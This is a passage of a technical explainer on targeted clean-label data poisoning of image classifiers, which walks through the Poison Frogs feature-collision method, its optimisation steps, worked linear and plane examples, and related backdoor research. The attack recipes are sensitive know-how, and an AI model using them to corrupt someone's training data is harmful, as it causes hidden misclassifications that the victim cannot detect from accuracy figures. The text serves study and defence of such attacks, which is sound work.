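# Feature collision and watermarking in data poisoning: how crafted training samples cause a targeted misclassification

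## The attack and the terms needed to describe it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training examples. In targeted clean-label poisoning, the attacker wants the system to misclassify one particular input and leaves its other answers unchanged. Suppose a program sorts small photographs into ten classes, including frogs and aeroplanes, and an attacker wants it to mistake one specific photograph of an aeroplane for a frog. The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a frog, changes its pixels slightly so that it still looks like a frog, and posts it on a website. The program's makers collect the picture, correctly label it "frog", and train the program on it along with thousands of others. The trained program recognises frogs and aeroplanes about as well as it would have otherwise, but it classifies that one aeroplane as a frog, even though nobody altered the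 aeroplane photograph or used it in training. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) attacked this pair of classes in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, using fifty altered pictures. Under favourable conditions, a single altered picture is enough.

The aeroplane photograph is the *target*, and aeroplane is its *true class*. Frog is the *base class*, the class the attacker wants the program to assign to the target. The clean frog picture the attacker starts from is a *base*, and the altered version that enters the training data is a *poison*. A poison has a *clean label* if a human annotator would agree with its label.

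### What a classifier learns, and where it can go wrong

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its makers gather a *training set* of examples, each with a *label* naming the right class. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers agree with the labels, so nobody writes the rules by hand. Labels for photographs usually come from human annotators, while labels for software may come from an antivirus service.

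Most of the classifiers in this field are neural networks, which process an input in layers. A picture enters as a list of pixel brightnesses, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. All the layers before the last make up the *feature extractor*, and its output is a list of the input's features. This list has 2,048 numbers in Inception v3, an image network used as a target in several of the early experiments. The numbers are the picture's coordinates in a 2,048-dimensional space, called the *feature space*. Training tends to bring pictures of the same class closer together in this space.

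Distance in feature space measures how alike two images are to the network, which can differ greatly from how alike they look to a person. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) based their attack in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* on this difference. Two images can be nearly identical pixel by pixel and still lie far apart in the deeper layers, so an attacker can move an image far in feature space, towards a class it does not resemble, while hardly changing its appearance.

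The last layer does something much simpler. Write f(x) for the features of a picture x. For each class k the layer computes a score, w<sub>k</sub> · f(x) + b<sub>k</sub>, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the class with the highest score becomes the answer. Between frogs and aeroplanes there is a flat surface on which the two scores are equal:

(w<sub>frog</sub> − w<sub>aeroplane</sub>) · f(x) + (b<sub>frog</sub> − b<sub>aeroplane</sub>) = 0

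This surface is the *decision boundary*. If frog and aeroplane are the two leading classes for a picture, its label depends on which side of the boundary its point falls. An attacker who cannot alter the target can still cause it to be misclassified in two ways. Training on the poisons can shift the boundary until the target is on the wrong side, or it can change the feature extractor so that the target's point moves across the boundary.

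Which of these can happen depends on how the victim trains. In *last-layer retraining*, the victim takes a network that somebody else has trained on a large collection, freezes the feature extractor, and fits only a new last layer to their own data. This takes little computation and little data. Because the extractor is frozen, every picture keeps its place in feature space, so an attacker with a copy of the same public network can compute beforehand where the target and the poisons will lie. In *full fine-tuning*, the victim also starts from a pretrained network but updates all its layers, so the points move during training. *Training from scratch* begins with random weights and with the poisons already in the data, so the final feature space does not yet exist when the attacker makes the poisons.

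Papers use different names for these settings. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), which compares poisoning attacks under common conditions, distinguishes training with a frozen feature extractor, end-to-end fine-tuning and training from scratch. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, uses "fine-tuning" when only the classification layer changes. Shafahi and colleagues use "end-to-end training" for full fine-tuning from pretrained weights. A result for "fine-tuning" in one paper may therefore concern a much easier attack than a result for "fine-tuning" in another.

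### Evasion, indiscriminate poisoning and backdoors

The best-known way to fool a classifier is evasion, which does not interfere with training. The attacker takes an input that the trained network classifies correctly and alters it, often invisibly, until it crosses the decision boundary. This requires control over the input, which the attacker sometimes lacks. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, but can send messages to people whose mail will be used to train the filter. Similarly, a visitor at a staffed security desk with face recognition has little chance to put on specially made glasses. Poisoning works in these cases because it changes the classifier rather than the input.

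Indiscriminate poisoning, the older form, also works through the training data, but it aims to make the classifier worse at everything. In its official taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces poisoning back to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms, followed in 2008 by attacks on spam filters. NIST calls this class availability poisoning, since a filter that errs often enough is unusable. The victim can usually detect the attack from ordinary accuracy figures.

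How much wrong labels lower accuracy depends on the classifier. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) replaced the labels of randomly chosen training images with wrong ones and measured accuracy on clean handwritten digits. With a fifth of the labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear method, fell from 90 to 83 percent. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. Neither classifier is a neural network, so these figures are more useful for illustrating the contrast between attacks than for predicting how a modern image model would behave.

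Khan and Abusaqer compared the label errors with a *backdoor* attack, in which the classifier learns from the poisons to associate a pattern, the *trigger*, with a class the attacker chooses. The attacker later adds the trigger to any input they want assigned to that class. Their trigger was a white square of three by three pixels in the corner of the image. When a fifth of the training images contained it, logistic regression's accuracy on clean digits fell by only a quarter of a percentage point, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack.

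Targeted clean-label poisoning shares that stealth but, in its basic form, has no trigger, so Schwarzschild and colleagues call it "triggerless". NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data. In the triggerless attack, the attacker does nothing once the poisons are in place. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to clean poisoned training data, also distinguishes the two by reach: a backdoor gives the attacker a region of input space, made up of every input with the trigger on it, while a targeted attack gives a single point. Schwarzschild and colleagues regard this difference in reach as more a habit of the literature than a necessity, since one could design a triggerless attack on a collection of inputs.

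Sources differ on how they separate feature-collision attacks from backdoors. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, treat "clean-label / feature-collision" as one labelling strategy for backdoors, and some backdoors do use collisions. Even Shafahi and colleagues write that the target gains a "backdoor" into the base class, though their attack has no trigger. The term "target class" is even more confusing, because Shafahi and colleagues use it for the target's true class, while Khan and Abusaqer use it for the class that the attacker wants.

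### The attacker's position

The attacker can add samples to the training set but cannot choose their labels, a restriction NIST calls the "label limit". It applies in many real settings. For example, a malware author can submit a file to the service that supplies a detector's training data, but the detector's makers or their antivirus tools will label it as malicious or benign. Similarly, someone who posts a photograph has no control over how an annotator labels it.

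Getting samples into the training set is the easier part of the attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that the public datasets Open Images, with about 9 million samples, and Amazon Products, with about 233 million, come from a wide range of sources, many of them unknown, and that datasets of this size are often infeasible to vet properly. Han and colleagues cite a demonstration by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a web-scale image collection, by buying expired domains that its index still pointed to.

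The poisons must be few relative to the training set, and each must look like an ordinary member of its class. Under the usual conditions, as Han and colleagues state them, the attacker replaces m base samples out of n, with m much smaller than n. Each poison keeps its base's label and adds a small change δ that alters no pixel by more than a *pixel bound* ε. The common notation ε = 8/255 means that any pixel may change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The bound is a substitute for human inspection. Some early attacks had no such bound and only penalised large changes.

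The attacker must also choose the target in advance and have a copy of it, or at least of its features. Cinà and colleagues remark that earlier work seldom states this requirement, although some attacks depend on it. A poison made for one aeroplane should not be expected to work on another. The attack succeeds only if the network classifies the target as the base class; any other misclassification counts as a failure. The *success rate* is the share of trials that succeed. The classifier should still work on other inputs, partly because a drop in accuracy would lead the victim to look for a cause. Suciu and colleagues measure this side effect by dividing the poisoned classifier's performance by the clean classifier's, and the attacker wants this ratio to be close to 1.

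What the attacker knows about the victim's network matters more than any of these limits. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker cannot see the network. Most black-box poisoning relies on a *surrogate model*, a network that the attacker trains as a stand-in, hoping that poisons made for it will also work on the victim's network. NIST reserves "white box" for an attacker who also knows the training data, and would call an attacker who has the model but not the data "gray-box". Shafahi and colleagues assume an attacker of this intermediate kind, although Schwarzschild and colleagues list this attack as white-box. The assumption is plausible at least for last-layer retraining, where victims often take their feature extractor from a handful of public networks that anyone can download.

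Suciu and colleagues thought the labels "white box" and "black box" too coarse and proposed four separate questions, abbreviated FAIL: which *features* the attacker can read, how much the attacker knows about the learning *algorithm*, which training *instances* the attacker has, and how much *leverage* the attacker has, meaning which features the attacker can change. For example, a company may publish its malware detector's algorithm but keep some of the features secret, so neither label describes an attacker who knows only what is published.

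### Why the attacker does not simply mislabel the target

An attacker who controlled the labels would not need these crafted samples. They could add a copy of the aeroplane photograph to the training set with the label "frog". Training pushes a network to predict the label of each training example, and a large network can usually fit even an example whose label contradicts those of similar examples. If the network fits this one, it will classify the same photograph as a frog at test time. Shafahi and colleagues call this a straightforward one-shot attack, and NIST notes that label flipping is effective whenever the attacker controls the labels.

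The clean-label condition prevents the attacker from adding the aeroplane photograph with the label "frog", because an annotator will label it "aeroplane". The victim would then have a correctly labelled copy of the input the attacker wants misclassified. An unaltered photograph of a frog, labelled "frog", doesn't help either, because it would not push the network towards misclassifying the aeroplane. The attacker needs an image that the annotator will label "frog" but that affects the network much as the mislabelled aeroplane would have.

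### Origins

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, developed a poisoning attack while studying why models make the predictions they do. An influence function is a statistical tool that estimates, without retraining, how a model's error on one test input would change if one training example were slightly different. Koh and Liang took a network that told dogs from fish, with every layer frozen except the last, and moved the pixels of a training image in the direction that most increased the error on a chosen test image. They then retrained the network and repeated the step, keeping the changes too small to see. To their knowledge, nobody had done this to an accurate neural network before; a 2012 attack by Battista Biggio and colleagues on an older kind of classifier had needed visibly altered images. Suciu and colleagues followed with StingRay,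 which starts from samples that already carry the desired label and lie near the target in feature space, then alters them to resemble it further. They applied it to images, malware detection and two other security tasks. Against the image network, however, the poisons had to fill at least an eighth of every batch, the small group of examples that a network processes at each training step. Shafahi and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on StingRay, dropped that requirement in *Poison Frogs* and combined two techniques: *feature collision*, which alters a base until its features nearly coincide with the target's, and *watermarking*, which blends a faint copy of the target into the base. Xinyun Chen and colleagues had already used watermarking in a 2017 backdoor attack, but their attacker also had to apply the watermark to the input at test time, whereas the target in *Poison Frogs* is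 unaltered. Feature collision is still used to test defences, and Han and colleagues included it among the seven attacks they tried against theirs in 2026.

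## How a colliding poison image is made

To make a colliding poison, Shafahi and colleagues search for the image that makes a weighted sum of two squared distances as small as possible:

p = argmin<sub>x</sub> ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target, b is the base and f is the feature extractor. The squared distance ‖ · ‖² between two lists of numbers is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. The poison p is the image x that minimizes the whole expression.

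The first term is the squared distance between the candidate image and the target in feature space, and it is zero when they collide exactly. It depends on the aeroplane's features, not its pixels, so the poison doesn't have to look like an aeroplane. The second term is the squared distance between the candidate and the base in pixel space, which keeps the poison looking like the original frog.

The number β sets the weight of the second term. If β is too large, the poison stays almost identical to the base and its features stay far from the target's, so it has little more effect than any other frog picture. If β is too small, the features match closely, but the pixels may change so much that the picture stops looking like a frog, and an annotator may discard or relabel it. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the attack with this penalty, one poison made from a picture of a cat was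 unrecognisable.

Shafahi and colleagues tuned β until the poisons looked realistic. They used 0.1 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. For the larger photographs of ImageNet they set β = 0.25 × 2048²/d², where d is the dimensionality of the base image, so doubling d divides β by four. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the image size and the network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) instead puts a weight μ on the feature term, so a large μ corresponds to a small β.

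### The algorithm

Because f is a deep network, no formula gives p directly, and the attacker has to approach it in many small steps. Shafahi and colleagues use forward-backward splitting, a general method for minimising a sum of two terms by handling each term separately. It works as follows:

1. Start with the base: x<sub>0</sub> = b.
2. Forward step: compute x̂<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i−1</sub> − λ∇L(x<sub>i−1</sub>), where L(x) = ‖f(x) − f(t)‖². The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the feature distance would grow if that pixel became brighter. Subtracting a small multiple λ of it, called the step size, brings the image closer to the target in feature space.
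3. Backward step: compute x<sub>i</sub> = (x̂<sub>i</sub> + λβb) / (1 + λβ). This is a weighted average of the new image and the base, so it pulls every pixel slightly back towards its original value.
4. Repeat the forward and backward steps until the features are close enough or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

The pull toward the base is weak in any one round. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the attack, they used β = 0.1 and a step size of 0.0001, so the base made up only 0.001 percent of the average. However, the pull acts in every round and grows as the image moves away from the base. If the process settles, it does so where the two steps cancel out.

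*A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting with a FASTA Implementation* (Goldstein, Studer and Baraniuk, 2014) explains that the backward step finds the image that minimises λ times the penalty plus ½‖x − x̂<sub>i</sub>‖². For the penalty β‖x − b‖² in the objective, this gives an average with 2λβ in both places where the published algorithm has λβ, so the published step corresponds to a penalty half as large. The difference hardly affects an attacker who tunes β by eye, but it must be accounted for when comparing values of β between implementations.

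The attacker could instead take ordinary gradient steps on the whole sum. With splitting, though, the largest safe step size depends only on the first term, so a heavier penalty doesn't force the attacker to take smaller steps.

Goldstein and colleagues' guarantee that the method finds the best solution covers only convex problems, where any solution better than all those near it is also the best overall. Feature distance in a deep network is not convex, so although the method often works well, it may miss the best image or never settle, and its result depends on where it starts. They recommend a good starting point and a limit on the number of rounds. The base is a natural starting point because its pixel penalty is zero.

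For Inception v3, Shafahi and colleagues allowed 1,000 rounds and stopped early if the poison came within 3 units of the target in feature space. They chose 3 because it was the smallest distance between any two training images in that space. Higher-resolution base images needed fewer rounds. For a small network trained on CIFAR-10, they used 12,000 rounds when making a single poison.

### A fixed bound on each pixel

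The penalty restrains the total change to an image but not the change to any one pixel. Changing a hundred values by one brightness level costs the same as changing a single value by ten. Shafahi and colleagues also describe a variant with a pixel bound ε:

minimise ‖f(x) − f(t)‖², subject to |x<sub>j</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

This version keeps the forward step but replaces the averaging with clipping, so it has no β. Suppose ε is 8 levels and a pixel in the base has brightness 120. The poison's pixel may then lie between 112 and 128, and if a forward step takes it to 131, the algorithm sets it back to 128. Goldstein and colleagues treat such limits as a special case of forward-backward splitting, with a penalty that is zero inside the limits and infinite outside them. The backward step then moves to the nearest permitted image.

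Shafahi and colleagues used a bound of 2 levels out of 255 against Inception v3, and the attack succeeded as often as it had with the penalty. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose 8 levels for their benchmark so that every attack would face the same restriction. If a collision needs larger changes than the bound allows, the algorithm stops before the poison reaches the target in feature space.

### Why small pixel changes are enough

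A simplified network with a single feature shows how changes of two brightness levels can matter so much. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel and colour, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The feature of a picture x is the weighted sum w · x, where every weight is +1 or −1, and G = w · t − w · b is the gap between the features of the target t and the base b.

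To close a positive gap, the attacker raises the inputs with weight +1 and lowers those with weight −1. All inputs have the same influence, and squaring makes uneven changes more expensive than even ones, so the cheapest solution is to change each input by the same amount d. (This assumes that no input is already so close to 0 or 1 that it has no room to move.) The feature then rises by 3072d, and the squared pixel distance is 3072d². The objective becomes

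(G − 3072d)² + 3072βd²

At the minimum its derivative with respect to d is zero:

−2 × 3072 × (G − 3072d) + 2 × 3072 × βd = 0

Dividing by 2 × 3072 gives G − 3072d = βd, and therefore

d = G / (β + 3072)

The remaining gap is G − 3072d = βd. With G = 24 and β = 0.1, each input changes by 0.0078, about 2 of the 255 brightness levels, and the remaining gap is about 0.0008. The feature moves by almost 24 because the 3,072 tiny contributions all have the same sign.

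*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument about linear models in general. The limit on the change to each pixel stays the same as images get larger, but the combined effect of the changes grows with the number of pixels. If the picture had only 100 inputs, closing the same gap would require changing each by 0.24, or 61 brightness levels, which anyone would notice.

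The direction of each change matters as much as the number of changes. If the attacker raised or lowered each of the 3,072 inputs by 0.0078 at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the feature would typically move by only about 0.4. This is why a network can tolerate random noise and still be vulnerable to a calculated change of the same size.

In this example, β is large only if it is comparable to 3,072, so a value of 0.1 has almost no effect. If β were 3,072, each input would change by only about one brightness level, and half the gap would remain. Under a pixel bound, a limit of 2 levels would be just enough to close the gap, and a limit of 1 level would leave about half of it.

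We can check the step size in the same way. If we ignore the tiny pull towards the base, each forward step multiplies the gap by 1 − 6144λ. With λ = 0.0001, the gap shrinks from 24 to 9.3, then to 3.6, and is below 0.01 after ten steps. With λ = 0.0004, each step overshoots and leaves a gap on the other side almost one and a half times as large as the one before, so the process never converges.

These changes wouldn't help the attacker if they also made the picture look like an aeroplane to a person. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning (2024)*, a change can move an image across a linear classifier's boundary without changing its true class if the classifier's weights point in a very different direction from those of the rule that determines the true class.

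### How real networks differ

A real feature extractor produces many features, and a poison has to match all of them at once. Zhu and colleagues count hundreds to thousands of constraints on each poison. Changing a pixel may bring one feature closer to the target and push another away, so the attacker can't move each pixel in the ideal direction for every feature. Matching so many features can also leave visible traces of the target in the poison.

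Real networks are not linear either, but many are piecewise linear, meaning that the network acts as a weighted sum within a small region of pixel space and has different weights in the next region. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are still linear enough for their explanation to hold. In one of their tests, a single step calculated on that assumption made a network misclassify 89.4 percent of altered handwritten digits.

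Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption by computing exactly where one linear region ends and the next begins along the line from an image to its altered version. The line crossed many regions, more than a line in a random direction did. The gradients along it differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250 percent on average. A gradient calculated once at the base image would therefore soon be out of date, which is a good reason to recompute it at every step.

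Sabour, Cao and colleagues had earlier tested the linear explanation on feature collisions in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016). They altered one image until its features matched those of another, changing each pixel by at most 10 levels. The bounded version of *Poison Frogs* has the same objective, although Sabour, Cao and colleagues didn't use their images for poisoning. On Caffenet, an image network with 4,096 features in the layer they matched, the distance between the features fell on average to 12 percent of its starting value. When they replaced the network with its linear approximation around the starting image and solved the problem again, the distance never fell below 80 percent of its starting value.

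The linear example therefore shows how small changes add up, but an attacker can do more to a real network than it suggests. Shafahi and colleagues attribute collisions to the complexity and nonlinearity of f. Training may not be the main cause, since Sabour and colleagues got equally close on a version of Caffenet whose weights were random and orthogonal. Their method was less reliable on low-resolution images and handwritten characters, where they sometimes had to allow changes large enough to make traces of the other image visible. Fewer pixels would also make a collision harder in the linear example, but Sabour and colleagues did not establish that this was the reason.

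### The poison as an adversarial example

A poison is also an adversarial example, the term for the altered input in an evasion attack. A clean network, one that has not trained on the poison, would classify the altered frog as an aeroplane because its features are almost the same as the target's. In the experiment on Caffenet, Sabour and colleagues altered 100 images to match the features of others. The network gave 95 of them the class of the image they were matched to, and none kept its original class.

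A poisoning attacker has to bring the poison image close to the target in feature space, because the victim will train on the poison with the label "frog", and the attack depends on the network then giving the nearby target the same label. Most adversarial examples don't need such a precise match. As Zhu and colleagues explain, an evasion attacker only needs the shortest route across the decision boundary, and the network does not adjust in response.

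Sabour and colleagues found that in 71 percent of pairs on Caffenet, the altered image and the one it was matched to had the same three nearest neighbours in feature space. Images altered only to get a wrong label did not fit in among their neighbours this way.

Adversarial training, a well-known defence, trains a network on correctly labelled adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it reduced a network's error on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. A poison is also a correctly labelled adversarial example, but the attacker chooses where it lies in feature space. Shafahi and colleagues point out that training on it can make the network more robust to altered frogs that it would otherwise classify as aeroplanes, while also causing the side effect their attack exploits, which is that the network classifies the unaltered target aeroplane as a frog.

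### What the attacker has to know

The attacker can compute the gradient from the feature extractor, a base image and the target's features. They do not need the last layer's weights because the objective does not include them. In the Inception v3 experiment, the victim trained that layer from random values after the attacker had made the poison.

A poison sample can also collide with the features of an altered target. *DRL-CLBA* (2026), a backdoor attack on speech classifiers, minimises the distance between the poison's features and those of a recording that contains a trigger.

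A collision holds only for the feature extractor the attacker used to compute it. Zhu and colleagues note that a small distance in one network's feature space doesn't guarantee a small distance in another's. In the linear example, suppose a second network has the same gap of 24 but its own +1 and −1 weights. If its signs are unrelated to the first network's, the poison's changes mostly cancel, and the feature typically moves by about 0.4. If the signs agree for three quarters of the inputs, the poison closes half the gap.

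Real networks share some weaknesses. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified, on average, 54 percent of the images made for one network, but usually not as the class of the image whose features they were made to match. That may be enough for an evasion attacker who wants any wrong answer, but a poison image has to lie near the target in the feature space of the network the victim uses.

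## How one poison moves the decision boundary when only the last layer is retrained

When the feature extractor is frozen, a colliding poison stays close to the target in feature space throughout training. Training can change only the last layer's weights, which determine the position of the decision boundary.

The poison is labelled "frog" but has the features of the target aeroplane, so it starts on the aeroplane side of the decision boundary. The last layer receives features rather than pixels, so it treats a colliding poison as a copy of the target with the wrong label. Training adjusts the weights until the layer classifies the poison as a frog, which usually moves the boundary past the target too, so the target is also classified as a frog. The target is not in the training set, so no sample with the same features and the label "aeroplane" counteracts this shift.

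A single training step shows why the two move together. Let s(x) = w · f(x) + c be the frog score of a picture minus its aeroplane score, so that a positive s means "frog". Let P = 1/(1 + e<sup>−s(p)</sup>) be the probability of "frog" that the network gives to the poison p. With the usual loss for two classes, a training step of size η on the poison adds η(1 − P)f(p) to w and η(1 − P) to c. The scores of the poison and the target t then change as follows:

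change in s(p) = η(1 − P)(f(p) · f(p) + 1)

change in s(t) = η(1 − P)(f(p) · f(t) + 1)

If f(p) and f(t) are nearly equal, so are the two changes. The factor 1 − P also helps explain how one sample can matter among thousands. This factor is close to 0 for a clean picture that the network already classifies confidently, and close to 1 for a poison that the network confidently misclassifies.

If the poison and the target have exactly the same features, any last layer gives them the same label, so the attack succeeds whenever the retrained layer gives the poison its assigned label. Most collisions are only approximate, and the outcome then also depends on whether the retrained boundary separates the two.

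### An example in the plane

Suppose the extractor produces only two features, so each picture is a point in a plane. The training set has two samples of the base class, at (−2, 0) and (−2, 1), and two of the true class, at (2, 0) and (2, −1). The target is at (2, 3). Let the last layer be a *maximum-margin classifier*, which separates the two classes with the line whose distance to the nearest sample, called the *margin*, is largest.

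On the clean data, the boundary is the vertical line x = 0, with a margin of 2. The target lies to the right of this line, on the side of its true class, so the classifier classifies it correctly.

The attacker adds a poison at (1, 3) with the base label. The line x = 0 no longer separates the classes, because the poison is on its right. The poison and the base sample at (−2, 0) both lie on the line y = x + 2, while the nearest true-class sample, (2, 0), lies on the parallel line y = x − 2. The widest gap between the classes is between these two lines, so the new boundary is halfway between them, at y = x. The boundary has turned by 45 degrees, and the margin has shrunk to √2, or about 1.41.

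| Point | Label in training | Clean boundary, x = 0 | Poisoned boundary, x = y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | base | base side, distance 2 | base side, distance 1.41 |
| (−2, 1) | base | base side, distance 2 | base side, distance 2.12 |
| (2, 0) | true | true side, distance 2 | true side, distance 1.41 |
| (2, −1) | true | true side, distance 2 | true side, distance 2.12 |
| Poison (1, 3) | base | true side, distance 1 | base side, distance 1.41 |
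| Target (2, 3) | none | true side, distance 2 | base side, distance 0.71 |

The target is now on the other side of the decision boundary, but all four clean samples are still on the correct side. A victim who tested the classifier on those four samples would find no errors.

A classifier can fit the poison without misclassifying the target. For example, the line x = 1.5 separates all five training samples and leaves the target on the correct side. The maximum-margin classifier uses a different line because this one passes within 0.5 of the nearest samples. As the poison moves closer to the target, the lines that can pass between them have smaller margins, and at an exact collision no line can separate them.

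A poison can be the training sample closest to the target and still fail to cause a misclassification. For a different target at (2.2, 2), the same poison is the nearest training sample, at a distance of 1.56, while the nearest true-class sample is 2.01 away. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest sample would get this target wrong. The maximum-margin classifier still gets it right, because the target lies just on the true-class side of x = y.

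According to Zhu and colleagues, the attack succeeds if the target is closer to the poison than the poison is to the boundary. Here the poison is 1.41 from the boundary, so any target less than 1.41 from the poison is on the same side. The first target is 1 away from the poison and meets the condition, while the second, at 1.56, does not. A target that fails the condition can still be misclassified. For example, a target at (2, 5) is 2.24 away from the poison but still ends up on the base side, because it is displaced away from the boundary. Zhu and colleagues use cases like the second target to argue for surrounding the target with several poisons instead of using one.

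### Dogs against fish

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on photographs of dogs and fish from ImageNet. They froze Inception v3's feature extractor and trained a new last layer on 900 photographs of each class plus one poison. After they removed test photographs that also appeared in the training data, 698 dogs and 401 fish remained. They used each of these 1,099 photographs once as the target, making a new poison and retraining the last layer for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) each time.

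The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets, with a median confidence of 99.6 percent in the wrong answer. Accuracy on the test pictures was 99.5 percent without poisoning, and poisoning lowered it by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at most. The average drop amounts to about two of the 1,099 pictures, one of which is the target.

To check the explanation, Shafahi and colleagues measured the angle between the weight vectors of the clean and poisoned last layers. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, mostly in the first epoch. They concluded that the attack might work even if the victim chose poor training settings.

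This large turn lowers accuracy only slightly. A turn of 23 degrees changes a weight vector in direction w to one in direction 0.92w + 0.39u, where u is some direction at right angles to w. If the clean pictures hardly differ from one another along u, the new term adds almost the same amount to all their scores, and the constant c can absorb it. Similarly, Koh and Liang's earlier attack on the same two classes tended to move a training image in a direction in which the other images varied little. In the plane example, too, the clean samples are spread out far less vertically than horizontally, so the boundary can turn with little effect on how they are classified.

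An attacker can alter one training image to cause errors on several test images. Koh and Liang altered a single training image to increase the average error on 30 photographs of the first author's dog, and the network then misclassified 16 of them. The altered image showed both a dog and a fish, and the network's confidence had been lower on it than on any other training image.

Koh and Liang attacked 591 test pictures one at a time and succeeded on 335, or 57 percent. Shafahi and colleagues compared this figure with their own 100 percent, but the two attacks worked under different limits. Koh and Liang altered one of the 1,800 images already in the training set, while Shafahi and colleagues added a new one. Koh and Liang also required the altered image to have the same 8-bit representation as the original, so saving it in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase the change. *Poison Frogs* allowed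 larger changes even in its stricter version, which limited them to 2 brightness levels. Koh and Liang succeeded on 77 percent of the test pictures with two altered images, and on all but one with ten.

Koh and Liang attacked only pictures that the clean network classified correctly, whereas Shafahi and colleagues attacked every test picture. At 99.5 percent accuracy, the clean network would already have misclassified five or six of those, which hardly changes the result. Feature collision was the stronger attack in this setting, but the gap between 57 and 100 percent does not measure how much stronger it was.

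### When the last layer can fit every sample

Shafahi and colleagues warn that an attacker can't generally expect a 100 percent success rate. They trained a last layer with 2,048 weights, one for each feature, on only 1,801 samples. They argue that with more weights than samples, the layer is certain to fit all the training data, including the poison, as long as no image appears twice.

In the plane example, adding a clean true-class sample at (0.5, 4.5) makes a perfect fit impossible. The poison at (1, 3) then lies on the segment between this sample and the true-class sample at (2, 0), so any straight line that keeps both on the true-class side keeps the poison there too. If the classifier gets the poison wrong, the attack fails even when the poison's features exactly match the target's. A third feature on which the poison differs from its neighbours would make a perfect fit possible again.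 In general, a flat boundary in a space of d features can separate up to d + 1 samples however they are labelled, provided that they are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. With 2,048 features the limit is 2,049 samples, well above 1,801.

For more than two classes, Shafahi and colleagues state the condition as

number of training samples ≤ number of features × number of classes

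because each class has its own set of weights. They tested a three-class version by adding 900 photographs of cats, which gave 2,700 clean samples against 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 weights. The attack succeeded on all 100 randomly chosen targets, and accuracy on clean test pictures was 96.4 percent.

This condition does not guarantee a perfect fit. For example, a problem with three classes and one feature could have samples at 0, 1 and 2 labelled dog, fish and dog. The condition holds because there are three samples and three weights. But the region where a class has the highest score is always convex, which on a line means an unbroken interval. If 0 and 2 are both classified as dog, so is 1, and no last layer can fit all three samples. In the three-class experiment, the samples outnumbered the features, so a perfect fit was not certain in advance. Even so, the last layer classified every training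 sample correctly in all of Shafahi and colleagues' experiments. This is not very surprising, because the clean classes were already easy to separate and only the poison lay away from the other samples with its label.

Each sample also has more control over the result when there are about as many features as samples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) studied this in *Rescaled Influence Functions* on several datasets, including dog and fish pictures represented by the same kind of Inception v3 features. They found that influence functions, the tool behind Koh and Liang's attack, typically underestimate how much a model changes when samples are removed. An influence function treats the curvature of the training loss as fixed, but with so many features a single sample can change it noticeably. Their correction divides each sample's estimate by 1 − h, where h is the sample's *leverage*, a number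 between 0 and 1 that measures how much the sample determines its own prediction. Leverage is usually small when samples greatly outnumber features, and it can approach 1 when they do not.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also added a mislabelled test picture to a training set of trucks and cars and fitted a linear classifier to frozen features. For the last layer, adding that picture is equivalent to an exact feature collision. The ordinary influence function again tended to underestimate how much it changed the classifier's output for the same picture, while the corrected estimate came much closer. This error doesn't undermine Koh and Liang's 57 percent figure, because they retrained the last layer to check whether each attack had worked.

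In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied how few training labels an attacker must change for some linear classifier to fit all the labels and put a chosen test point in the attacker's target class. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large dataset, and their program computes upper and lower bounds instead. In one collection of handwritten digits, changing two labels out of thousands was enough for such a classifier to read a 0 as a 4. Their definition only requires that such a classifier exists, so the victim's training might produce a different one that also fits the labels but reads the digit correctly.

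A victim can also prevent a perfect fit through *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, derived its effect for kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training samples. Suppose that m poisons lie almost exactly at the target, that the similarity of a sample to itself is 1, and that the clean samples have little influence at that point. The prediction for the target then moves towards the poisons' label by the fraction

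m / (nλ + m)

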